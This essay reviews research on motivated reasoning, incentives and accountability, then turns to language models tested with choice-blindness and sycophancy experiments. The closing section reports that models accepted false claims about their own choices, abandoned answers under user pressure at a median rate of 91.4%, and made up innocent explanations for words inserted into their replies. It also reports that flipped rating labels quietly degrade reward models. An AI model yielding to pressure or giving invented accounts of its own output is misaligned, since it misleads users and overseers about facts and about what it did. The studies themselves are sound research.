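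Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, centred his theory on this danger, which Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) call identity-protective cognition in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with their group can lose the trust of friends, and sometimes work. Bending the evidence towards the group's view is therefore good for each person, even though everyone suffers from the bad policies that result when they all do it.

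Kahan and his colleagues think group loyalty rarely shapes factual beliefs, and does so only when a position on the question has become a sign of membership. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. Consistent with this, McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement across a wide range of contentious scientific issues. Better reasoners in their studies mostly held more pro-science beliefs, whatever their politics.

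In *Socially adaptive belief*, the philosopher Daniel Williams makes a more general argument that people form some beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to react well to them, and that others often reward groundless beliefs and punish reasonable ones. He applies this to confabulation as well as politics. Someone who always has a reason for what she did may look more competent than someone who says she doesn't know. Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling* introduces an interview in which he connects such beliefs with signalling. People might even show loyalty better by holding a belief that outsiders find absurd than by holding a sensible one, because hardly anyone would hold the absurd belief by accident.

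A theory of socially rewarded belief has to explain why people would believe what their group or audience rewards instead of pretending to. They could pretend, as some participants in the choice blindness experiments did, and keep both their friends and an accurate view of the world.

### Skin cream and handguns

Kahan and colleagues tested their theory on 1,111 American adults in 2013. Some participants read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes and saw a table like this one.

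| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. The cream did harm, since about 75% of those who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Proportions are the right comparison because more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it. The researchers chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would make the cream seem to work. One was to compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, and the other was to compare those 223 with the 107 people who got better without the cream.

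Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with columns for cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. In half of the tables on each topic, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. They also measured participants' numeracy, meaning their ability to work with numbers and inclination to think carefully about them.

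Highly numerate people did much better than others on the skin cream question. On the gun ban question, answers split along political lines and were less accurate. The split was larger among the people best able to read the table, whereas misunderstanding should have made it smaller among them.

Kahan and his colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively. Suppose a numerate supporter of gun control glances at the data and the ban seems to have worked. She likes that answer, so she stops there and gets it wrong. If the ban seems to have failed, she works out the proportions and gets it right. A less numerate supporter may be just as keen to check but not know how. On this account, wanting a particular answer made some people more accurate, because they did the arithmetic when they disliked their first impression.

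The finding about numerate people has repeatedly failed to replicate. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a similar task about immigration. Participants' values affected how they read the numbers, but the highly numerate were no more polarized than anyone else. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the original study using a plan they had publicly registered in advance. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists theirs among four studies that failed to find the effect. It adds a fifth, from 2023, which tried to address criticisms of earlier replications and also failed to find it.

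Kahan's side had made such complaints before, in a post on his website (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017) replying to two researchers who had reported a failed replication. The post questioned whether their study, which mainly tested a way to reduce bias, was a convincing repeat of the original. That was a fair question about one study, but the objection is harder to defend now that more replications have failed. People may well read political numbers in a partisan way, but there is now little reason to think that being good with numbers makes this worse.

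### Partisans who start from different beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise a problem with even the successful experiments. Researchers typically randomly assign partisans evidence that favors one side or the other, and take any difference in how they judge it as a sign of motivation. But evidence that favors a person's side usually also fits what that person already believes, and it is reasonable to trust a source more when it agrees with beliefs one has good reason to hold.

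Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this precise. Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that gun bans reduce crime, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a study that finds that bans do reduce crime. Beforehand, each thought the study was equally likely to be sound, in which case its finding would be correct, or worthless, in which case it was equally likely to find either result. For Anna, a sound study had an 80% chance of giving this result and a worthless one had a 50% chance, so she should now think the study is sound with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. Ben should put it at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. They now disagree about whether the study is sound, even though neither wants a particular answer to be true.

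Participants in the gun-ban experiment only had to say what the table showed, so strictly speaking their opinions about guns were irrelevant. Still, a surprising result is a good reason to suspect a mistake. A shopkeeper whose accounts show a loss in her busiest month will add up the figures again, even if the shop isn't hers.

Partisans' starting beliefs may themselves come from years of wishful thinking. That could be true of Anna and Ben, but an experiment can't show it if their beliefs are already far apart when it begins.

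### News about one's own guess

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) avoided the problem by giving people news tailored to what they already believed. In one question, he told participants that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016. Participants gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs.

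A computer then told them either that the answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants estimated how likely it was that their message came from True News, and accurate estimates improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

Suppose a woman guesses 50, and a message says the answer is greater. True News would send this message if the answer were above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50. Because she considers both cases equally likely, the message gives her no evidence about which source sent it. The same is true for someone who guessed 90, so different starting beliefs no longer give people a reason to trust the news differently.

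Thaler put nine political questions to people in the United States, of whom 627 preferred the Democrats and 270 the Republicans. On average they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was wider among stronger partisans. People trusted messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the country, less than messages that suited their party but more than those that didn't. A preregistered replication a year later gave the same main results.

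People also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points. This follows from the way their guesses go wrong. If someone guesses too high because she would like the number to be high, Fake News tells her that it is even higher, and True News tells her that it is lower than her guess. People did not trust Fake News more on the neutral questions.

Half of the participants could revise their guesses, and they were more likely to follow a message that suited their party than one that didn't. If some were cheering for their party rather than reporting what they believed, they would already have done so in their first guess and had no reason to go further. The first guesses may also have been hasty, and a second look at the question may have brought more of their party's arguments to mind. Thaler found that people spent about 15 seconds on the page whichever way the news went, which counts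 against this explanation without ruling it out. Even so, a second look that brings up only one side's arguments is close to what Kunda meant by motivated reasoning.

The experiment answers the objection about starting beliefs better than the earlier ones did. The 9-point gap is modest, however, and doesn't show how much of the disagreement between real partisans comes from motivation. The experiment also provides little evidence about why people favour their own side. The participants worked online, without friends watching, so none risked losing anyone's respect. They were also more inclined to trust news that they had outperformed other people, and no party rewards that belief. Comfort alone could explain the results, as Caplan would expect, though a habit of agreeing with one's friends might also persist when they aren't there.

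### Debaters who come to believe their side

At a debating competition, the audience rewards speakers for arguing the side they were assigned. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organizers announced a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union, and randomly assigned each team to argue for or against it. Teams had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. The researchers asked the debaters three kinds of question just before they spoke and again after an hour of debate.

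Debaters first estimated the probability that a factual statement helpful to one side was true. One such statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for Britain in the Schengen Area. The debaters then estimated the probability that most teams arguing for the motion in the other rooms would win, which didn't depend on their own skill. They could earn money for both answers. Last, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The table shows how much more debaters arguing for the motion favoured it than those arguing against it.

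| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of helpful facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Chance that other teams on the same side win | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Charity donation, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

All of these gaps except the first one for charity are too large to put down to chance. Before the tournament the two groups' factual beliefs had been the same, and everyone knew that sides were assigned at random, so nobody could take an assignment as a hint about which side was right. This avoids the difficulty Tappin and his colleagues describe. The next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its size just after the debate.

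The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies, such as Babcock and Loewenstein's lawsuit experiments. The gap in factual beliefs was about half as large among more experienced debaters as among the others, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on the gap or the overconfidence. The judges, many of them former debaters, predicted the bias fairly well, so knowing about it doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it.

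Listening to the other side didn't remove it either, though debaters could name 3.5 opposing arguments on average afterwards, up from 2.8. The gap between left and right on factual questions did shrink, from 4.6 points to 1.4, perhaps because many debaters had argued against their own politics. They seem to have learned from the debate on matters where they weren't defending a position.

Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. In their 15 minutes, debaters thought of, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and then judged the case by the arguments they had. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. Mayraz raised the same possibility about the lawsuit experiments. The rest of each gap could be wishful thinking, but the study can't show this.

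### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

The psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. A liar may hesitate or look nervous, and listeners notice this, whereas someone who believes the falsehood has nothing to hide. If so, natural selection could have favoured people who came to believe whatever they benefited from making others believe. This would also explain why people adopt their group's opinions instead of just pretending to share them.

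The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a rival account, in which reasoning evolved to produce arguments that convince other people, so it naturally finds arguments for one side. On this account, people come to believe their own case as a by-product, and the belief need not help them win the argument.

Both theories predict that debaters will drift towards their assigned side. The theory that people deceive themselves in order to persuade also requires believers to be more persuasive. Schwardmann and colleagues could test this because they had asked debaters about the facts before assigning sides, and some debaters then happened to get the side they already leaned towards. Judges gave these debaters slightly higher scores, but chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one study in ten, and the researchers call the result only indicative.

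A debate may also be a poor test of the advantage. The judges know that debaters argue whatever side they draw, so a speaker who doesn't believe her case isn't lying to anyone and has nothing to hide. Sincerity should matter more when listeners are worried about being deceived. In an earlier laboratory study by Schwardmann and van der Weele, 688 people took an intelligence test, and some knew that they would have to persuade others that they had done well. Those people rated their chances of having done well about 6 percentage points higher than the others did. Schwardmann and colleagues report that this and two other laboratory studies support von Hippel and Trivers.

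On this theory, listeners who are good at spotting lies give a speaker who wants to mislead them a reason to believe his own false claims, which makes him more sincere but less accurate. Financial advisers may be an example. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study showing that advisers put their own savings into the same poorly performing funds that they earn commissions for selling. An adviser who does this isn't lying to his clients, so looking for signs of dishonesty would not protect them. But the commissions may not be the cause of his belief, since he could have held it before he sold any of the funds.

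## Whether a stake in being right makes people more accurate

Schwardmann's debaters and Weeks's cancer patients had reasons to prefer one answer, so their mistakes are weak evidence about people who only want to be right. The causal reading should be most likely to hold when people gain from a correct answer and don't mind which answer that is. Experimenters can come close to these conditions by paying people to solve problems with definite solutions. The Tübingen photograph study used a small raffle as an incentive, but economists have offered far larger rewards.

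### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, ran their experiment in Nairobi, where their budget could pay for very large bonuses. Each of 1,236 university students first answered two questions for no bonus, then two of another kind for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30 or $130. Chance determined which bonus a student could earn. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of about $120.

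The questions tested for four well-known errors. One is base-rate neglect, paying too little attention to how common something is. In the mammography problem, 1% of 40-year-old women have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive in a routine screening, how likely is she to have cancer?

It helps to imagine 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. Of the 990 who don't have cancer, about 95 test positive too. That makes 103 positive results, only eight of which come from women with cancer, and 8/103 is about 7.8%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

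(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

People usually answer far too high. A typical wrong answer is 80%, which is the chance of a positive result if the woman has cancer.

Another problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show a 3, an 8, green and brown. A friend who doesn't always tell the truth says that every even-numbered card is green on the back, and the student has to turn over only the cards that could expose a lie. Many people choose the 8 and the green card. The right choice is the 8 and the brown card, because an even number behind the brown would break the rule, while no number behind the green could.

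The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 shillings, but then the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120. The correct answer is 5 shillings.

The last error was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Students generated a number close to 20 or 80 from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

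The researchers also gave easier versions of two of the problems. They presented the mammography question as counts of women, with a diagram, and turned the card task into checking the ages and drinks of customers in a bar. The table shows the results for everything except anchoring. The last column compares how long students took with the larger and smaller bonuses.

| Problem | Correct with no bonus | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Correct with $130 bonus | Extra time with $130 |
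|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 25% | 25% | 32–33% | 52% |
| Card task, numbers and colours | 12% | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Card task, customers in a bar | 53% | 59% | 62% | 28% |

Students offered the larger bonus clearly tried harder, spending about 40% longer on each question across all the tasks than students who could earn $1.30. But they did significantly better only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%. In the anchoring task, students whose number was near 80 gave estimates about 30 higher than students whose number was near 20, whatever the bonus.

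The study was large enough to rule out a gain of more than three or four percentage points from a big reward on the harder versions of the base-rate and card problems. It could not rule out gains of 14 to 18 points on the easier versions, so a big reward may help somewhat there. The comparison with no bonus is also less reliable, because the unpaid questions always came first.

Money probably helped with the bat and ball because people can easily check the tempting answer: adding 10 and 110 shows them that something is wrong. In the card task, people who have chosen the 8 and the green card can look at them for another minute without noticing a problem. Students rated their confidence in their answers to the two versions of that task at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and confidence hardly varied with the bonus. Students who were sure of their answers had little reason to keep looking for a mistake.

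Changing the story about the cards improved accuracy much more than money did. When the students had to catch underage drinkers, more than half knew to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, though the logic was the same as with numbers and colours. Enke and colleagues suggest that solving hard problems requires looking at them in the right way, and that trying harder doesn't easily lead people to do so. In their data, an additional minute spent on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of answering it correctly.

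Experts expected the bonuses to help more than they did. The researchers told 68 economists and Harvard students how well people had done without a bonus, and asked them to predict how well people did with each bonus. On average, they thought the small bonus would improve performance by about 25%, and the large one by another 25%. They correctly predicted that people would still make many errors even with the large bonus.

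### Effort and skill

The Nairobi results fit an older pattern. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for doing well. The most common result was no change in average performance, although higher pay often made people's answers less scattered. They included studies they knew of and studies from four leading economics journals, and they invited readers to treat the review as an informed essay. They also found some studies in which rewards reduced anchoring, unlike in Nairobi.

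Rewards helped most with tasks that people can do but find tedious. In one study, people tried to remember 28 procedures that auditors look for in a company. Those who earned money for each one recalled 12.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When they only had to recognize the procedures on a list, the averages were nearly the same, at 16.3 and 15.8. Payment can make people search their memory for longer, but persistence does little to help them recognize an item on a list.

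In a few studies, rewards made people less accurate. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to guess from students' grades which of them had won honours. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants generally used it and got 66% right. Those who could earn ten cents a guess tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63% right. The difference is small, but people who badly want to be right may be less willing to follow a rule that they know will sometimes be wrong.

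Camerer and Hogarth explain these results by comparing thinking to production in a factory. Effort is the labour, and a person's existing skills and methods are "cognitive capital". Pay increases effort, which improves the result if the person has the skill the task requires and hasn't been using it fully. It does little if the task is so easy that everyone already succeeds, or if the person lacks the skill. In one accounting study, pay cut the error rate from 44% to 21% among people who scored high on a test of perceptual ability, but only from 46% to 41% for the whole group.

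This comparison also suggests the best defence of the causal reading. An experiment lasts an hour or two, which is too short to learn much statistics. Over several years, people with something to gain can take classes, ask for advice and practise. Camerer and Hogarth therefore think laboratory studies may understate the effect of rewards elsewhere. A radiologist who worries about frightening healthy women has a reason to find out what a positive mammogram means, and once she knows, she will answer the Nairobi question correctly without being paid.

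Caring can make a radiologist accurate by leading her to learn the calculation, but a colleague who learned it to pass an exam, and has never thought about it since, will also get 7.8%. The radiologist's caring explains how she acquired the skill, and the skill explains why her answer is right. The defence therefore supports the claim that people usually become reliable by caring, but doesn't show that they must.

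### Having to justify oneself

Money is a rather artificial stake. The critics of AI are more interested in social stakes, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues in particular emphasize that people are accountable for their judgments. Psychologists have studied accountability by telling participants that they will have to explain themselves to someone.

In the standard review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, and that only some kinds encourage careful, self-critical thought. For that, people need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their conclusions.

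*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) illustrates why these conditions matter. The experiment asked 325 people about capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition fees and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, with a conservative, or with someone whose politics they didn't know. Half wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and the rest did so afterward.

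Raters scored the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. An answer that considered only one side of the capital punishment debate scored 1. An answer that weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3, and higher scores required the writer to connect the considerations.

| Expected audience | Complexity when thoughts came first | Complexity when opinions came first |
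|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People considered the most sides of an issue when they didn't know what their listener thought and hadn't yet taken a position. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, because these people seem to have looked for objections before anyone could raise them. Once people had committed themselves to a position, expecting a conversation instead led them to list reasons why they were right.

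People who knew their listener's politics had the easier option of agreeing. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, those who wrote their thoughts first and expected no audience averaged 4.80, compared with 5.49 for those expecting a liberal and 4.37 for those expecting a conservative. Flattery doesn't fully explain the shift, because people's private notes also leaned towards the listener's side, and the shift was smaller when the researchers took the notes into account. Some participants had apparently imagined the other person's point of view and been partly persuaded by it.

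Complex thoughts about the death penalty aren't necessarily more accurate, so this experiment can't show that accountability makes people right. Studies of questions with correct answers have mixed results. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for American intelligence agencies, cite experiments in which accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. In others, accountability made people stick with failing investments or pay more attention to irrelevant details. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports experiments in which having to explain how they had reached a judgment made people less confident but didn't change their accuracy or their strategy.

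According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, earlier studies found that accountability reduced bias only when people were biased because they hadn't paid attention to all the evidence or to their own reasoning. Like money, fear of embarrassment can make a person check again, but it can't teach her a method she never learned.

An organization can also reward people for results rather than for good arguments. Tetlock and Mellers point out that this gives people a stake in their score, which they can raise without becoming more accurate. Division managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses required earnings to rise every year, changed the timing of shipments to produce those increases. An intelligence analyst whose boss counts correct predictions could similarly add easy ones.

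Rewarding results can still make people more accurate when the scoring is hard to manipulate and they have time to learn from it. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a ten-month tournament in which more than a thousand people forecast world events. The organizers randomly assigned them to be accountable for the quality of their reasoning, the accuracy of their forecasts, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than those accountable for neither. Those accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning, and their lead grew over time.

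This is better evidence for the causal reading than anything from Nairobi. The forecasters had months to improve and could learn, as events unfolded, which of their forecasts had been wrong, while the students in Nairobi had no such chance during the experiment. Camerer and Hogarth had guessed that rewards would do little without feedback and that feedback would do more with rewards, and the growing lead fits this well. The tournament doesn't show how much the forecasters would have improved if they had wanted to be right just as much but never learned the outcomes.

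### Paying for correct answers about politics

Small payments seem to make people answer political questions more accurately. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the US budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and two colleagues asked Americans questions that typically divide the parties, and offered some of them money for correct answers. The payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When people could also earn a smaller amount by saying they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%.

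Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found much the same in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015). They asked two nationally representative samples of Americans about the economy, which supporters of the president's party usually describe more favourably than its opponents do. Paying for correct answers narrowed this difference, and so did an on-screen message asking people to be accurate.

These results may mean that payment changes what people believe. A Democrat who would normally settle for the first answer that suits her party might think harder with a dollar at stake, remember something inconvenient and change her mind. Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning allows for this, as does the formula b = p + s/k, in which payment raises k, the cost of error.

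The other interpretation is that payment reveals what people already believed. Without payment, some people use a survey question about inflation under Reagan to criticize him, even though they know the right answer or know that they don't know it. Payment gives them a reason to say so.

The results for "don't know" support the idea that payment reveals beliefs. Someone who sincerely believes that inflation rose under Reagan should expect to earn more by saying so than by taking the smaller sum for "don't know". Many people took the smaller sum, which suggests that their usual answers expressed loyalty more than belief. Prior and his colleagues also think that many people treat factual questions about the economy as requests for an opinion unless prompted otherwise. But their results fit both interpretations, because a request for accuracy could make people think harder as well as answer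 more honestly.

Payment may also make some people less sincere. A voter who thinks the government's unemployment figures are fraudulent may still give the official figure if researchers will pay for it. Her answer would count as more accurate, even though she was only repeating what someone else believed. Surveys like these can't easily distinguish her from a voter who was exaggerating before payment was offered.

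*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Steve Rathje, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether political news headlines were true. Small payments for correct judgments made people more accurate and reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. In another condition, paying people to pick out headlines that their political allies would like made their judgments of truth less accurate.

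That last experiment separates the two kinds of stake better than most because it used similar payments and headlines for both. Rewarding people for being right improved their judgments, while rewarding them for pleasing the group made their judgments worse.

People may have already known that the other party's true headlines were probably true, but not said so until they had a stake in being right. If the stake had mainly made them think more carefully, one might expect them also to have rejected more of the false headlines that favoured their own side. This inference isn't conclusive, because careful thinking may not expose a made-up story to someone who doesn't know the facts.

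Paying people to be accurate doesn't always remove all of their bias. Some remained in both Thaler's news experiment and Mayraz's wheat experiment, which rewarded accuracy. The most likely explanation is that people hold biased beliefs and also give careless or partisan answers, and that payment mostly improves the answers rather than the beliefs.

The argument about truthfulness depends on whether payment improves sincerity or accuracy, in Williams's sense. If the money only reveals what people already believe, it makes them more sincere but no more accurate. That would still give the causal reading some support, because people with a stake in giving the right answer said more true things. But it would also mean that the respondents who were unpaid, as people are in most conversations about politics, could have told the truth and chose to cheer for their party instead, which is close to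 what Frankfurt meant by bullshit.

### Why groups solve the card task

Nothing in the Nairobi experiment helped much with the abstract card task, which at most a fifth of students solved at any level of pay. Letting people talk to each other helps much more. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave American undergraduates a version of the task. Of the 32 students who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six students.

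A group has more chances to include someone who can solve the problem, so some improvement is inevitable. If each student has a 9% chance of finding the answer, a group of five will include at least one solver with probability

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38

and a group of six with probability 0.43. Even if every solver had convinced everyone else, then, only about 40% of the groups should have succeeded. The 9% comes from just three students, however. If the true figure were 20%, about two thirds of the groups of five would have included a solver, and the groups' success would be much less surprising. What is clear in either case is that the right answer usually won. In a group of five with one solver, four people started out wrong, and simply following the majority would have kept them wrong.

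Moshman and Geil concluded from the discussions that the students had reasoned their way to the answer, rather than giving in to pressure or copying someone who seemed clever. A student who wants to turn over the green card has to say why. Another student can then ask her what she would learn from finding an odd number on the back. She would learn nothing, because the friend never said that odd-numbered cards couldn't be green. When she was working alone, she had no reason to ask herself that question.

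Mercier and Sperber made results like this central to *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), where they propose that reasoning evolved for argument. On this theory, one-sided reasoning looks like a defect only when someone is thinking alone. In a discussion between people who disagree, it divides the work efficiently, because each person argues for one answer and the others look for its weaknesses. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lazy about their own arguments and demanding about everyone else's.

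Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested this prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), using the method of the choice blindness experiments. People solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. They then judged what they were told were other people's arguments about the same problems, but one was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong, so they weren't just being contrary.

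These people were able to find their own mistakes but didn't do so until they thought the mistakes were someone else's. In Nairobi, a bonus worth a month's income didn't make students examine their own arguments on the card task as closely as they would a stranger's. They spent more time on the problem, but they may have spent it confirming the answer they already had.

Discussion works well for the card task because a person who sees the right answer can demonstrate it to the rest. It helps less when nobody can demonstrate the answer or when everyone starts on the same side. Mercier and Sperber expect a group that already agrees to collect more reasons for its view and become more extreme. People also need to be free to concede. Schwardmann's debaters heard an hour of opposing arguments and still favoured the side they had been assigned, but conceding would have lost them the debate.

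A stake in being right improves accuracy mainly when people could do better by trying harder. It makes them search their memory longer, check their answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding the two prices, or stop giving answers just to support their political party. It helps much less when they lack a necessary skill, when they never find out that they were wrong, or when nobody contradicts them.

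A follower of Haugeland could reply that contradiction helps only people who care about being right, since anyone else would ignore it. That may be true of people, and none of these experiments tested it by including someone who didn't care in the discussion. But the students who worked alone presumably cared about the puzzle roughly as much as those who worked in groups, so caring can't explain why the groups succeeded so much more often, though it may have been necessary for their success.

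## Language models given the same tests

The people in these experiments all cared about something, so their results can't show how a speaker with nothing at stake would do. If the critics of AI are right, language models are such speakers. Researchers have recently given models versions of the choice blindness and motivated reasoning experiments, and in one case tested people on the same material. The comparison is rough because a test designed for people often measures something else when a model takes it.

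### People who rate chatbots

Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings usually pay people to read two answers to the same message and pick the better one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters can tell when someone has switched their pick.

Fifty raters, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of answers. In half of the rounds, they then had to explain their choice on a page that showed one answer under a heading identifying it as their choice. In four of those rounds, the page showed the answer they had rejected. It didn't label the answers A or B or show the pair again. The raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

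However, the raters confabulated in only 42 of the 182 unreported cases (23%), giving explanations that fitted only the answer on the page. One rater had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page displayed one that called Lucifer himself a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate". In 69 cases (38%), raters described the answer they had originally picked, as the Irish pension savers often did, and in the other 71 they were too vague to classify. Wu treats the 69 cases as signs of implicit memory, but those raters may have written what they remembered without rereading the page.

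Some raters were probably covert detectors, who noticed the swaps without saying so. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu points out that a company collecting ratings gets the wrong label whether or not the rater noticed. But noticing does affect whether those nine people were sincere.

The raters may also have had weak preferences to begin with. They agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of their choices may have been close to random.

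Developers use human judgments like these to train reward models, programs that predict how much people will like an answer. Wu also tested how much damage wrong labels do, by flipping some of the labels in a standard dataset and training two small reward models on the result. In one model, flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. In the other, halving the gap took about 33%. Flipping 10% lowered the usual measure of accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer might not notice the damage.

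### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu then gave 200 such pairs to 15 models from eight companies. Each model picked an answer and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had picked the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. In a pilot run, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, but after being told that it had preferred that answer, it praised it as focused and clear.

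A model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so its original choice and reasons were still available to it. The gap between the 1.5% and the raters' 91% therefore doesn't show that speakers with nothing at stake know their own choices better. A fair comparison would let the raters consult a record of their original answers.

Wu therefore removed the reasons, so that the model's first reply contained only its choice. Four of the 15 models then accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false account, and one model accepted it less often. Wu concludes that some models had only been comparing the message with the wording of their earlier explanation, while others could return to the two answers and judge them again.

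That conclusion is questionable because the choice was still visible in the conversation. If a model had written "B", that answer was enough to show that it had not chosen A. The models that agreed they had chosen A may have deferred to the user, as some people do with a confident experimenter, rather than lost track of their choice.

Another condition makes this more plausible. The message described the model's choice correctly but added, without argument, that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Thirteen models took a clean version of this test, and they gave way at a median rate of 91.4%. Models that had firmly corrected a false account of their choice mostly abandoned that choice when told the other answer was better, a behavior researchers call sycophancy.

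At that rate, the user's opinion was deciding almost every case, although changing a preference isn't the same as saying something false about it, and second thoughts are reasonable when two answers are about equally good. Wu didn't put the human raters under the same pressure, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have resisted it better. People in Tetlock's accountability experiment also leaned towards the views of the listener they expected, but by less than one point on a seven-point scale.

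### Changing the words as a model writes them

The Lund experimenters changed what participants held in their hands. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) came closer to this by altering a model's answer while the model was writing it. It tested 19 models that anyone can download on easy questions, such as how many days are in a week. Each time a model wrote "the", a program replaced that word with an unrelated one, such as "scarf" or "rowboat", and the model had to continue from there.

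Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been substituted. Between 1% and 46%, depending on the model, remarked that a word was out of place, and some of these offered an innocent explanation. One model, whose answer contained "Rowboat", apologized and wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" Another claimed that it had been trying to be playful.

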